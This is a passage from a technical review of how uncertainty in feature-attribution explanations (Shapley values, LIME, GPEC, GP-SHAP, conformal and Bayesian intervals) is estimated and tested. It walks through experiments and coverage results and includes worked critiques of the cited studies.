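Nobody knows how complex the boundary is for real data, so Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, which should make the boundary smoother. For the tabular datasets, they used XGBoost, a tree ensemble, and penalised the number of leaves. For the images, they penalised neural network weights. The table gives the average uncertainty without the penalty and with the strongest one.

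| Dataset | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
| Online shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.031 → 0.031 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| German credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| MNIST digits | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.025 → 0.008 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.378 → 0.063 | 0.030 → 0.007 | 2.605 → 0.666 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 → 0.028 | not run | not run |

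On the tabular data, GPEC's uncertainty clearly responds to regularisation, while BayesSHAP's hardly does. GPEC has no such advantage on the two sets of greyscale images. On MNIST, its uncertainty fell by 67 percent, compared with 68 percent for BayesSHAP and 70 percent for BayesLIME. Hill and colleagues suspect that regularisation makes explanations more stable in general. The uncertainty of BayesSHAP and BayesLIME probably fell because it comes from the misfit of a linear function, and a smoother network is closer to linear. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, GPEC's uncertainty barely changed.

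The WEG kernel never exceeds 1, so the posterior variance doesn't either, whatever the units of the attributions. Expressing the attributions in percentage points would multiply them by 100 but leave the band unchanged. The average of 2.665 for German credit is too large to be a variance, so it must be an interval width. But Shapley values of a probability can only lie between −1 and 1, so the interval is wider than their entire range. It therefore seems safer to use GPEC to rank inputs by uncertainty than to draw its bands around attributions.

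GPEC computes its widths quickly once the boundary samples exist. For 100 inputs from the census data it took 0.11 seconds, against 140 seconds for BayesSHAP, although BayesSHAP's time includes computing the attributions and GPEC's does not. For 100 MNIST images and all ten digits, GPEC took 13 seconds and BayesSHAP almost 12 hours. Preparing GPEC took 36 minutes for the census data, 22 minutes for German credit and 94 minutes for MNIST. At these speeds, GPEC's total time, including preparation, would match BayesSHAP's after about 14 images on MNIST. On German credit, which contains 1,000 people, that would take about 28,000 applicants.

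Hill and colleagues also applied GPEC to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from 27 features of 3,329 patients in a US health survey, with attributions from BayesLIME. For five patients with unusually low sodium, sodium had almost no importance but its uncertainty was in the middle third, and Hill and colleagues recommend a closer look. Two overnight hospital stays counted strongly towards the prediction while three or four did not, and these explanations also had raised uncertainty. They suspect that the model overfitted because few patients had that many stays. The case study shows how a user might read the output, but they did not check whether the flagged explanations were worse than the others.

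### A prior over Shapley values

GPEC models each feature separately, with a kernel that has no connection to how the attributions arise. Chau and colleagues derive the kernel from the definition of the Shapley value. They put a GP prior with kernel $k$ on the model $f$, which makes the Shapley values at different inputs jointly Gaussian, as in GP-SHAP. If $\mathbf{v}_x$ holds the payoffs at input $x$, the covariance between the attributions at $x$ and at $x'$ is the matrix

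$$\kappa(x,x') = A\;\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{v}_x,\mathbf{v}_{x'})\,A^\top,$$

with one row and one column per feature. This is the Shapley prior. Given attributions already computed at some inputs, the usual formulas for a GP posterior, with $\kappa$ in place of $k$ and noise variance $\sigma_\phi^2$, predict the attributions at a new input. With $n$ explained inputs and $d$ features, the matrix to invert has $nd$ rows.

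The rent model shows what the matrix-valued kernel adds. Take as prior all linear models whose two coefficients are independent with variance 1, and use the conditional game with a correlation of 0.8 between area and rooms. The attributions, measured from the average rent, are

$$\phi_1 = (x_1-0.4x_2)\,\beta_1 + 0.4x_1\,\beta_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.4x_2\,\beta_1 + (x_2-0.4x_1)\,\beta_2.$$

Between the flat at $(1,1)$ and a second flat at $(2,0)$, which is very large but has an average number of rooms, the kernel is

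$$\kappa = \begin{pmatrix} 1.52 & -0.32 \\ 1.28 & -0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 1.28 links the attribution for rooms in the first flat to the attribution for area in the second. A separate GP for each feature would have zeros off the diagonal and could not use this link. The first flat's attributions are 160 and 140 euros. Under this prior they determine both coefficients, so without noise the GP predicts the second flat's attributions exactly, as 480 and −80 euros. The attribution for rooms is negative because a flat that large would normally have more rooms.

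Chau and colleagues also prove that the predicted attributions are always the Shapley values of some game, and they give its payoffs. This result is weaker than it may seem, because any list of numbers is the Shapley values of a game without interactions. It does not guarantee that the predicted attributions add up to the real model's prediction minus its average prediction. If the model is available, comparing the two totals is an easy check.

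The method needs only the inputs and their attributions, whereas FastSHAP, a neural network that also predicts Shapley values, needs access to the explained model during training. Predicting explanations is worthwhile when someone wants many of them from one model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which proposes another such predictor, points out that few people outside industry need that many explanations before the model changes.

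### The diabetes experiment

To test the Shapley prior, Chau and colleagues used the records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 features, the same dataset on which they had compared men and women. They trained a GP, a random forest and a neural network to predict disease progression, and explained them with GP-SHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP respectively. For each set of explanations, they trained predictors of the attributions on 70 percent of the data and tested them on the other 30 percent. They compared a GP with the Shapley prior against a random forest and a neural network that predicted all 10 attributions at once. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds.

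The Shapley prior had the lowest root mean squared error for all three explainers. The TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP results are more informative than the GP-SHAP result, because GP-SHAP's attributions come from the same construction as the prior. None of the competitors was a GP with an ordinary kernel, and with only about 310 training patients, any smooth method might beat a forest or a neural network. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the Shapley structure. The GP-SHAP attributions were the easiest to predict on average, which Chau and colleagues explain by the smoothness of GPs.

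The experiment measured the error of the predicted attributions but not the coverage of their 95 percent intervals. Each split held out about 1,300 attributions, so the experiment could easily have measured coverage by counting how many fell inside their intervals.

### What the doubt is about

If the explainer is deterministic and the model is fixed, the attribution at each input is a single number that we can compute. A GP fitted to attributions at other inputs gives this number an uncertainty band only because we haven't computed it yet. The band shrinks to zero at inputs that have been explained, and running the explainer at any other input removes it there too. The band describes uncertainty in interpolating between explained inputs and, in GPEC, how much less we should trust that interpolation because of the decision boundary.

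The GP's band does not measure uncertainty about the attributions of the data-generating function. In the rent model, one explained flat was enough to predict the second flat's attributions with no uncertainty. But if the coefficients have standard errors of 50 euros, the true function's attributions at the second flat are 480 ± 141 and −80 ± 78 euros. Under a more flexible prior, the band would not vanish after one explanation, but it would still shrink as more flats were explained, even if the number of observed rents stayed the same. In GPEC's test on German credit, a stronger penalty removed 91 percent of the uncertainty with no applicants added to the data. A classifier that had learned a complicated true boundary perfectly from unlimited data would still have wide bands.

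Chau and colleagues propose a more ambitious reading, which assumes that a true data-generating function exists, that every fitted model approximates it, and that the computed attributions are noisy observations of the true ones. However, the regression treats the noise as independent across inputs, although a fitted model's errors are not. If the estimated coefficient for area is 50 euros too high, the attribution for area is too high for every large flat. Explaining 1,000 more flats narrows the band without correcting this error. Estimating $\sigma_\phi$ from the attributions would not reveal the problem either, because the attributions are perfectly consistent with each other.

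One advantage of a band for the explainer's output is that its errors can be observed. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) use these errors to calibrate a band in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*. They train a regression model to predict TreeSHAP attributions, compute the true TreeSHAP values for a separate calibration set, and record the errors for each feature. With 99 calibration inputs, the 95th smallest error gives a 95 percent interval for a new input from the same population, without requiring a correct prior. This follows from the rank argument used for posterior draws.

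On 30 datasets, the plain regression models were significantly faster than TreeSHAP, but their intervals have the same width for every input. Versions that adjusted the width using nearest neighbours were significantly slower than TreeSHAP, which defeats the purpose of approximating the values. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) replaces the separate guarantees for each feature with one for the similarity between the whole approximate explanation and the exact one. The same calibration would work for the Shapley prior, with its standard deviations setting the relative widths of the intervals.

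Hill and colleagues argue that users, like the doctor in their example, apply an explanation to similar inputs, which fails near a jagged boundary even if the explanation is exact. They cite work linking complex boundaries to worse generalisation and greater vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and suggest responding to high uncertainty by explaining more nearby inputs or being careful. They do not claim to measure uncertainty about the data-generating function. Chau and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty of predicted explanations could guide experiments towards inputs where a chosen feature has a large effect.

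The argument for a stability warning is convincing, but the decision boundary is an indirect way to measure stability. GPEC uses only the points where the classifier's output crosses ½. If a tree model's probability jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 at some cholesterol level, the attributions jump too, but the kernel is unaffected. Explaining slightly altered copies of the input would reveal the jump. BayesSHAP takes about five seconds to explain 100 copies of a German credit input, but almost 12 hours for 100 copies of an MNIST image, so for images a rough warning based on the boundary may be the best practical option.

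## Tests where the true attributions are known

Nobody can observe the attributions of the function that generated a real dataset. To measure coverage, researchers therefore simulate data from a function they choose and count how often the bands contain its attributions. This tests how a method handles model uncertainty. To test how it handles estimation uncertainty, they can use a real model if it has few enough features to evaluate every coalition. They compute the exact Shapley values, withhold some of the payoff information from the method, and check whether its intervals contain the exact values.

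### Two nearly identical features

Marx and colleagues tested their three constructions on linear models with three Gaussian features. The first two have a correlation of 0.99, and the third is independent of both. They drew 100 sets of true coefficients from a standard normal distribution and simulated 100 observations from each, with noise variance 1. The table gives the coverage of 95 percent intervals, with their average width in brackets.

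| Method | Correct prior or none needed | Wrong prior mean | Wrong prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted models | 51% (0.25) | not run | not run |
| Posterior draws | 95% (0.97) | 75% (0.86) | 96% (0.87) |
| Simulated datasets | 96% (1.05) | 99% (1.06) | 98% (1.06) |
| Near-optimal models | 100% (3.93) | not run | not run |

Intervals based on the spread across refitted models were a quarter as wide as those from posterior draws and missed the true attribution about half the time. The refitted models use ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients of two correlated features towards each other. Because the refitted models share this bias, their spread does not reflect it.

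A linear model with independent standard normal coefficients is a GP with kernel $k(x,x') = x^\top x'$, so the row for posterior draws tests a GP attribution band. The test is easy because the kernel and noise level are exactly right and the rank argument already guarantees at least 95 percent coverage. The result confirms that the software matches the proof. It is not evidence about a squared exponential kernel with learned length scales, or about the conditional averages that GP-SHAP has to estimate.

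The true attributions in the test come from a formula that Marx and colleagues derive for linear models. Their derivation makes the attributions add up to the prediction, but they should add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The formula is still correct here because all features have mean zero, so the average prediction is zero. It would give wrong attributions for features with other means, such as floor areas in square metres.

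The paper gives the coverages a margin of ±0.001, which is much too small to be their sampling error. Each coverage comes from 100 true models with three intervals each, and these intervals are not all independent, because the errors for the first two features almost mirror each other. The standard error of a coverage near 95 percent is therefore about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 95 from 96 percent.

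Coverage here is also an average over features. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.50 for each of the first two coefficients and 0.10 for the third. A method could reach 95 percent by always covering the easier third feature and covering each of the other two only 92.5 percent of the time. Even with an exact posterior, all three intervals would contain the true values for only about 90 percent of the models.

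The sets of near-optimal models never missed, but they are four times as wide as the sets that use a prior. The bound that determines their tolerance for linear models is

$$\epsilon_n = \frac{4Mw}{n}\,\lVert X\rVert_F + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Here $w$ limits the length of the coefficient vector, and $M$ limits the difference between a model's prediction and the true function. $\lVert X\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared feature values, about 17 in this test. Even with $M = w = 1$, the bound is 1.06. A model then counts as near-optimal if its training loss is up to 2.1 above the minimum, which is only about 1. With that tolerance, the first coefficient could lie anywhere within about 10 of its best-fitting value, so the limit $w$ probably keeps the average width down to 3.93. The bound also requires a finite $M$, which does not exist for Gaussian features,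 so the guarantee does not strictly apply to this test.

### A wrong prior

In a further test, Marx and colleagues kept the prior mean at 0 but drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 1. Coverage by the posterior draws fell to 75 percent. When they instead halved the variance of the true coefficients, coverage stayed at 96 percent. In both cases, the sets calibrated on simulated datasets covered slightly more than before, and Marx and colleagues describe these sets as unnecessarily cautious.

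The fall to 75 percent is hard to explain from the setup as described. As in the rent model, the data determine the sum of the first two coefficients much better than their difference. The posterior standard deviation is 0.10 for the sum and 1.0 for the difference, compared with 1.41 for both under the prior. Raising the mean of every coefficient from 0 to 1 raises the expected sum from 0 to 2 and leaves the expected difference at 0. So the prior is wrong only about the sum and the third coefficient, which the data determine well. This error shifts the posterior mean of each by only a tenth of its posterior standard deviation, so coverage should stay close to 95 percent.

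For the halved variance, the same calculation gives 97 percent, close to the reported 96. The figure printed for the wrong mean, 0.7511, also does not correspond to a whole number of intervals out of 300, so it may come from a different run.

A wrong prior mean can reduce coverage this much if it is wrong about the difference between the first two coefficients. Suppose the first coefficient exceeds the second by 3 on average, while the prior mean of the difference is zero. The posterior corrects only about half of this error. The intervals for the first two features then contain the true attribution 68 percent of the time, and the average coverage over all three features is 77 percent. When features are correlated, the prior matters most for how the effect is divided between them, and a separate interval for each feature describes this division.

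### Intervals for irrelevant features

Nonlinear functions are a harder test. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, propose RuleSHAP, a Bayesian regression on the features and on yes-or-no rules from a random forest, such as "$x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_3 > 0.8$". Its horseshoe prior pulls most coefficients close to zero but barely shrinks the large ones. Each posterior draw of the coefficients gives a set of marginal Shapley values, so the intervals around these values reflect model uncertainty.

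The test function is a standard one that Jerome Friedman proposed in 1991:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \varepsilon.$$

Spadaccini and colleagues simulated 100 datasets at each sample size of 500, 1,000 and 3,000. The features lie between 0 and 1 with pairwise correlations of 0.3, and five further features have no effect. The noise has variance 100 and accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in the outcome. They compared 95 percent credible intervals from RuleSHAP, its predecessor HorseRule, and BART, a Bayesian model that sums many small trees.

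They report how often the intervals exclude zero. In the marginal game, the true attribution of an irrelevant feature is zero at every input, so for these features, how often the intervals exclude zero is their error rate. RuleSHAP had the lowest error rate and excluded zero most often for relevant features. The two rates were closest together for BART, so it distinguished relevant from irrelevant features least well.

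HorseRule's errors probably arise because it uses the same outcomes twice. Each tree in the forest learns from about 63 percent of the observations, and the regression then estimates coefficients for the rules from the same data. The rules fit these outcomes by construction, but the regression does not correct for this, so the intervals are too narrow. RuleSHAP instead trains one forest, simulates new outcomes from its predictions plus noise, and takes the rules from a second forest trained on the simulated outcomes. It also removes linear trends before looking for rules.

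An interval for a relevant feature can exclude zero and still miss the true attribution, as an interval from 3 to 4 does when the true value is 2. The simulations could have measured coverage (how often the intervals contain the true attribution) directly, because the true attributions are known. For example, the attribution for $x_4$ is $10(x_4-0.5)$, a formula that Spadaccini and colleagues use in a separate test of accuracy. They acknowledge that coverage still needs a thorough analysis.

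The test function also suits RuleSHAP, because the effects of $x_4$ and $x_5$ are exactly linear. The attribution from a linear term is the slope times the distance from the feature's average, and its standard error is proportional to that distance, so the intervals for a feature's linear term either all exclude zero or all include it. With 1,000 observations, the slope of $x_4$ is about eight standard errors from zero, and so is every attribution of $x_4$, however small. A high rate for small effects therefore partly reflects the choice of function.

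In the accuracy test, which used five simulated datasets per setting, RuleSHAP did not detect the effect of $x_3$, a symmetric curve with no linear part, at small sample sizes. HorseRule and an ordinary random forest recovered it better, but they also assigned effects to the irrelevant features. The true attributions of $x_3$ range from −1.7 to 3.3, so a narrow interval around zero would miss most of them. An average over all five relevant features can hide this failure.

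### Confidence intervals without a prior

Intervals that need no prior do not have to be as wide as the sets of near-optimal models. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals with ordinary $1/\sqrt{n}$ widths, but for a global target. They consider the marginal Shapley value $\phi_a(X)$ of feature $a$ under the data-generating function and average its size over the population:

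$$\theta_p = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi_a(X)|^p.$$

For $p=1$ this is the mean absolute Shapley value, which most software plots, and for $p=2$ it is the mean square. In the rent model, where area has a coefficient of 200 euros, the mean absolute value for area is 160 euros and the mean square is 40,000. The interval describes how much area matters across the city's flats and is not an error bar for any particular flat.

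The obvious estimate trains a model, computes its Shapley values and averages their squares. Suppose the estimated attribution at some input is $\phi + e$ instead of $\phi$. Its square is

$$(\phi+e)^2 = \phi^2 + 2\phi e + e^2,$$

and the term $2\phi e$ usually shrinks too slowly for a valid confidence interval. Whitehouse and colleagues add a correction, which on average equals $2(\phi+e)$ times the difference between the true and the estimated attribution:

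$$(\phi+e)^2 + 2(\phi+e)(-e) = \phi^2 - e^2.$$

The term proportional to $e$ cancels. If the true attribution is 200 euros and the estimate is 210, the uncorrected square is too high by 4,100 and the corrected one is too low by 100. A second correction uses the prediction errors on fresh observations to cancel the first-order effect of errors in the trained model. The final estimate averages the corrected expression over all pairs of observations, and the interval is the usual $\pm 1.96$ standard errors.

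The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under several conditions. The remaining term $e^2$ must be small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the typical error of the estimated attributions must fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The models that supply these estimates must be fitted on separate data.

The mean absolute value is harder because $|\phi|$ has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and let $\beta$ grow with the sample, so that the smoothing error disappears. This requires more accurate attributions. If the density of $|\phi_a(X)|$ is bounded near zero, their error has to fall faster than $n^{-3/8}$.

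Another condition limits the correlation between features. The proof needs the mixed inputs that the marginal game creates to be reasonably common in the population. Formally, the ratio

$$\omega(x_1,x_2) = \frac{p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)}{p(x_1,x_2)}$$

must have a finite moment of order slightly above 2. The paper calls this a mild assumption. For two standard Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, however, it is quite strict. At the point $(t,-t)$, the integrand of $\mathbb{E}[\omega^2]$ is proportional to

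$$\exp\!\left(-2t^2 + \frac{t^2}{1-\rho}\right),$$

which tends to zero for large $t$ only if $\rho < 0.5$. So the theorem covers neither the rent model, with its correlation of 0.8, nor the test with a correlation of 0.99. The interval might still work there, but nothing in the theory guarantees it.

The normal approximation breaks down for an irrelevant feature because all its attributions are zero, which makes the limiting variance zero. Whitehouse and colleagues recommend keeping the estimated variance at or above a fixed positive constant. This protects coverage but makes intervals wider than necessary for features with little or no effect.

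Their simulations test the accuracy of the estimated attributions but not the coverage of the intervals. The data came from a nonlinear function of five correlated Gaussian features, and neural networks estimated the attributions of one feature, with and without a correction of the kind described above. The reference values came from averages over 12,000 simulated inputs. With the correction and all data used for both networks, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 with 500 observations to 0.14 with 20,000. Without the correction and with the data split in half, it fell from 1.75 to 0.29. Because the two setups also differ in how they use the data, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, although the paper reports that the correction consistently helped.

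These numbers also allow a rough check of the conditions. As the sample grows 40-fold, from 500 to 20,000 observations, the mean squared error would have to fall by a factor of more than 6.3 to meet the condition for the mean square, and more than 16 to meet the one for the mean absolute value. It fell by a factor of 4.8. With only six repetitions, the shortfall from 6.3 is within the margin of error, but the gap to 16 is large. Although the theory requires the faster rates only in the limit, it would be risky at these sample sizes to rely on the intervals for mean absolute values without a coverage test.

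### Decisions with every coalition evaluated

A test on a fixed model can use the model's exact Shapley values as the truth. Slack and colleagues instead checked BayesSHAP against values from the same regression run with more perturbations, so their check cannot detect an error that persists as the number of perturbations grows.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) use exact values in their audit of typed decision models, which read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One model, Laya, is openly available. Another, Jev, is available only through an online service that rounds the probabilities to two decimals. A user might want to know how much each word of a message contributed to a decision, and how uncertain the rounding makes that contribution.

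Brom and Li divided each sentence into at most eight words or groups of words, which gives at most 256 coalitions. For each coalition, they deleted the words outside it and used the log-odds of the chosen option, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, as the payoff. They computed all payoffs for 1,000 Portuguese and 1,000 English sentences. Jev's unrounded probabilities are unknown, so they tested the intervals on Laya, whose probabilities they rounded in the same way.

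Rounding matters much more for log-odds than for probabilities. A reading of 0.50 means log-odds between −0.02 and 0.02, and a reading of 0.98 means log-odds between 3.66 and 4.18. A reading of 1.00 means only that the log-odds are at least 5.29. For Jev, the full sentence had such a reading in 71 to 79 percent of cases.

The intervals come from a Bayesian model in which each word and each pair of words has an effect and every payoff lies within its rounding range. The model gives 90 percent intervals for the Shapley value and for the removal effect, which is the drop in log-odds when one word is deleted from the full sentence. The table compares these intervals with those from KernelSHAP and BayesSHAP. Paired figures are for Portuguese and English unless labeled otherwise.

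| Intervals from | Games | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian pair model | drawn from its own prior | word effects | 90% |
| Bayesian pair model | same, half the coalitions read 1.00 | word effects | 88% |
| Bayesian pair model | pair effects fitted to real decisions | word effects | 81% |
| Bayesian pair model | real, rounded | Shapley value | 64%, 72% |
| Bayesian pair model | real, rounded | removal effect | 59%, 55% |
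| KernelSHAP | real, unrounded, five and eight words | Shapley value | 91%, 90% |
| KernelSHAP | real, rounded | Shapley value | 59%, 63% |
| BayesSHAP | real, rounded | Shapley value (probability) | 31%, 33% |

The first row shows that the software is correct. The fall in the rows for real decisions is far larger than sampling error, and Brom and Li explain it by the information lost in rounding. If the rounded value is 1.00 for most coalitions, we can tell from the data that the log-odds are high but not how high.

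This can only be part of the explanation. When the payoffs came from the model's prior, coverage was still 88 percent with half the coalitions at 1.00. A correct model's intervals widen when information is missing, so rounding alone does not make coverage fall. Coverage fell when the games no longer resembled draws from the prior, and again when they contained interactions among more than two words, which the model does not represent. Rounding makes such errors worse because the prior then determines more of the result.

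A test without rounding supports this. Brom and Li fitted the same model to the exact payoffs of 256 random coalitions and predicted the payoffs of other coalitions. The intervals covered these payoffs 92 and 89 percent of the time, as they should, but the removal effects only 49 and 59 percent of the time. A removal effect depends on two coalitions, the full sentence and the sentence without one word, and a random sample consists mostly of coalitions far from both. Intervals that cover payoffs well can therefore still fail to cover the attributions computed from them.

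BayesSHAP did worst, even on the probability scale, where rounding changes each payoff by at most 0.005 and a Shapley value by at most 0.01. Rounding cannot be the main reason for its failure unless its intervals were about that narrow. On the log-odds scale, it covered only 24 and 23 percent. These results are far below the 88 to 98 percent in Slack and colleagues' check.

If a service rounds its outputs, the rounding ranges alone can be used to bound each word's effect, without a model. If the full sentence scores 0.98 and the sentence without a word scores 0.50, the effect of removing that word is between 3.64 and 4.20 in log-odds. If the full sentence scores 1.00 instead, the effect is at least 5.27. If both score 1.00, the effect has no finite bound in either direction, which is the case for 58 to 67 percent of the words for Jev. Still, at least one word certainly supports the decision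 in 60 to 70 percent of decisions, though the most influential word can be identified in only 17 to 21 percent.

These bounds are often too wide to be useful, but their width accurately reflects what the readings show. They assume that the service returns the same answer every time. When Brom and Li repeated a question, about 5 percent of Jev's probabilities changed by more than 0.01, so the bounds are not completely reliable.

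They also planted a known structure in Laya by adding sentences with invented words to its training data. Either of two interchangeable words was enough to trigger a particular decision, so removing one should change little. The Bayesian model had to detect this redundancy from the rounded probabilities. It scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an index of pairwise interactions with no error bars scored 0.90. A plausible reason, which they did not test, is that the Bayesian model's intervals for pair effects were too wide to exclude zero. Its intervals for single words, by contrast, were too narrow.

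### Accuracy on expensive games

ShaplEIG's low error on small budgets was measured in games with 8 to 101 players, where the players include XGBoost hyperparameters, pieces of training data and parts of an image. Rundel and colleagues use a GP partly because, they say, GPs provide well-calibrated uncertainty even with little data.

A low error does not confirm that claim. ShaplEIG's GP models the payoffs as practically noise-free, so multiplying its prior variance $\sigma_\nu^2$ by 100 does not change the estimated Shapley values. Nor does it change which coalition is chosen next, because the information gain depends only on a ratio of variances. But it makes every interval ten times as wide. Two versions of the method could therefore have the same error even if the intervals from one contain 30 percent of the true values and those from the other contain all of them.

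Uncertainty about payoffs is a poor guide to uncertainty about attributions because the Shapley value weights payoffs unequally. In a game with ten players, an error of 1 in the payoff of player 1 alone changes that player's Shapley value by 0.1, while the same error in the payoff of a coalition of five changes it by only 0.0008. The Hamming kernel gives both payoffs the same prior variance, and there are 252 coalitions of five but only 10 single players. A rule that always evaluates the most uncertain payoff does not account for these weights and can use many of its evaluations on coalitions that have little effect on the attributions.

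Counting how many of the exact Shapley values fall inside ShaplEIG's intervals after each evaluation would also test whether the intervals have the right width, using the same values that measure the error. The early evaluations would be the most informative, because the fitted mismatch factors are least reliable then.

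## Tests on real data and with users

Real datasets come without known attributions, so studies that use them cannot measure coverage and rely on other checks. A band can do well on all of these checks and still miss the correct attribution. Marx and colleagues check whether their intervals shrink with more data and are narrow enough to rank the features. Other studies check whether an explanation stays the same when someone repeats the calculation or slightly changes the input, and a few ask people to make decisions with it.

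### Narrower bands with more data

The GP-SHAP bars for California house prices generally became shorter when Chau and colleagues used more training data. For a GP this is almost guaranteed. If the settings stay fixed, one more observation at an input $x_0$ lowers the variance of an attribution $\phi_i$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_i, f(x_0) \mid D\bigr)^2}{\tilde k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2}.$$

This amount is never negative, so the bars can grow only if the larger dataset changes the kernel's settings or the estimated feature distribution. Adding three copies of every record would also shorten the bars, although the copies contain no new information.

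Intervals are less certain to narrow with more data when the model is a neural network. Marx and colleagues trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and explained each network's prediction for the same image of a 2. They computed each pixel's attribution with DeepSHAP and its interval with their method of calibrating on simulated datasets. The intervals narrowed quickly as the training set grew and had almost no width by 10,000 images.

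Marx and colleagues suggest that networks trained on MNIST may end up with similar explanations even when data are scarce. They also say the result may show how important the prior is, which seems the more serious possibility. The real labels don't affect the width of this method's intervals, which depends on how well training recovers networks drawn from the prior. A network with small random weights gives nearly the same output for every image, so its attributions are close to zero and easy to recover. A prior that mostly produces such networks would give narrow intervals regardless of how the real digits were labelled.

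The results are also easy to overinterpret, because they consist of upper and lower bounds for every pairing of 784 pixels with ten possible digits. Even if each of these 7,840 intervals had 95 percent coverage, about 392 would miss the true value on average.

Marx and colleagues also used the method to compute intervals for each feature's mean absolute Shapley value on eight tabular datasets. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance and narrow intervals in the MPG dataset, which covers cars' fuel consumption. The intervals supported fewer conclusions about which features matter more in the wine data, and hardly any in the protein data.

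The narrow intervals for cars are surprising because heavy cars usually have large, powerful engines, so the data should determine the joint effect of weight, engine size and power much better than each feature's share. The intervals may still be right, but the experiment doesn't confirm this. For the protein data, the intervals overlap because the estimated importances are close together compared with the widths. Marx and colleagues suggest that competing models may use different features, but competition between models fitted to the real labels cannot widen these intervals, because the widths come only from simulated labels.

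### A ranking that changes with the computing budget

Chau and colleagues also explained a GP trained on data from 569 breast cancer patients, with 30 features measured from images of tumour cells. For one patient, "worst fractal dimension" and "worst perimeter" had mean attributions of similar size, but the first was much more uncertain. When they ranked the features over the whole dataset by the absolute value of the mean attribution, "worst concave points" came before "worst fractal dimension". The order reversed when they ranked by the mean of the absolute value, which also depends on the uncertainty.

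A small example shows how this happens. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.10. For a Gaussian attribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}|\phi| = s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2s^2} + \mu\bigl(2\Phi(\mu/s)-1\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.100 for the first feature and 0.104 for the second, so the uncertain feature moves ahead. If more data halved its standard deviation, its score would fall to 0.082 and it would drop back, with both means unchanged.

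Chau and colleagues used BayesGP-SHAP for this ranking, and the variance it adds to account for sampling coalitions also raises the mean absolute value. Two analysts with the same model and patients could therefore rank the features differently if one sampled more coalitions. A ranking by mean attribution with separate error bars is easier to interpret.

### Running the explainer again

The oldest way to test an explanation is to repeat it, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran four explainers repeatedly on two datasets: medical records of 768 people, used to predict diabetes, and synthetic data with 100 features. They measured how much the ranking of the features varied between runs. In the table, 0 means the same ranking every time and 1 means no agreement.

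| Method | Diabetes | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| BayesLIME | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CXPlain | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The most repeatable method on one dataset was the least repeatable on the other. The standard deviation of KernelSHAP's attributions on the synthetic data was about $3\times10^{45}$, which looks like a numerical failure.

BayesLIME did badly on both datasets, although Slack and colleagues found it more stable than LIME in a different test. They compared the explanations of nearby inputs and recorded the largest ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in the input. On this measure, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 percent more stable than LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP was not significantly more stable on the German credit data. Smaller attributions score better because halving every attribution halves the ratio,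 and an explainer that always returned zero would count as perfectly stable.

Madaan and colleagues also expected important features to have more precise attributions, but found almost no correlation between importance and precision (0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data). The regression formulas predict roughly this, because random perturbations give every coefficient about the same sampling variance. To make the attributions of important features more precise, they changed LIME's sampling so that these features vary over a wider range. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the top feature's attribution fell from 0.011 to 0.0092, but the average over the top two features rose from 0.0117 to 0.013.

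Widening the perturbation range can make LIME's estimate more precise, but it also changes what LIME estimates. For the function $x^3$ at $x=1$, an unweighted linear fit to Gaussian perturbations has a slope of 3.75 if their standard deviation is 0.5, and 6 if it is 1.

When Madaan and colleagues used LIME to explain 1,000 inputs from each dataset, the explanations for a sizeable group of inputs barely varied between runs. They call these inputs "stable instances" and recommend them for earning users' trust and for scientific discovery. The first recommendation is reasonable if the user only wants to know what the model does. For scientific discovery, repeatability is far too weak a criterion, because rerunning LIME on a badly fitted model reproduces the model's errors, and because every input would be a stable instance under a deterministic explainer such as TreeSHAP.

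### Uncertain predictions and unstable explanations

More recent studies examine whether the uncertainty of a prediction can indicate that its explanation will be unstable, before anyone computes that explanation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measure epistemic (model) uncertainty by the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble. When this variance is high, they propose either skipping the explanation or using a more thorough method.

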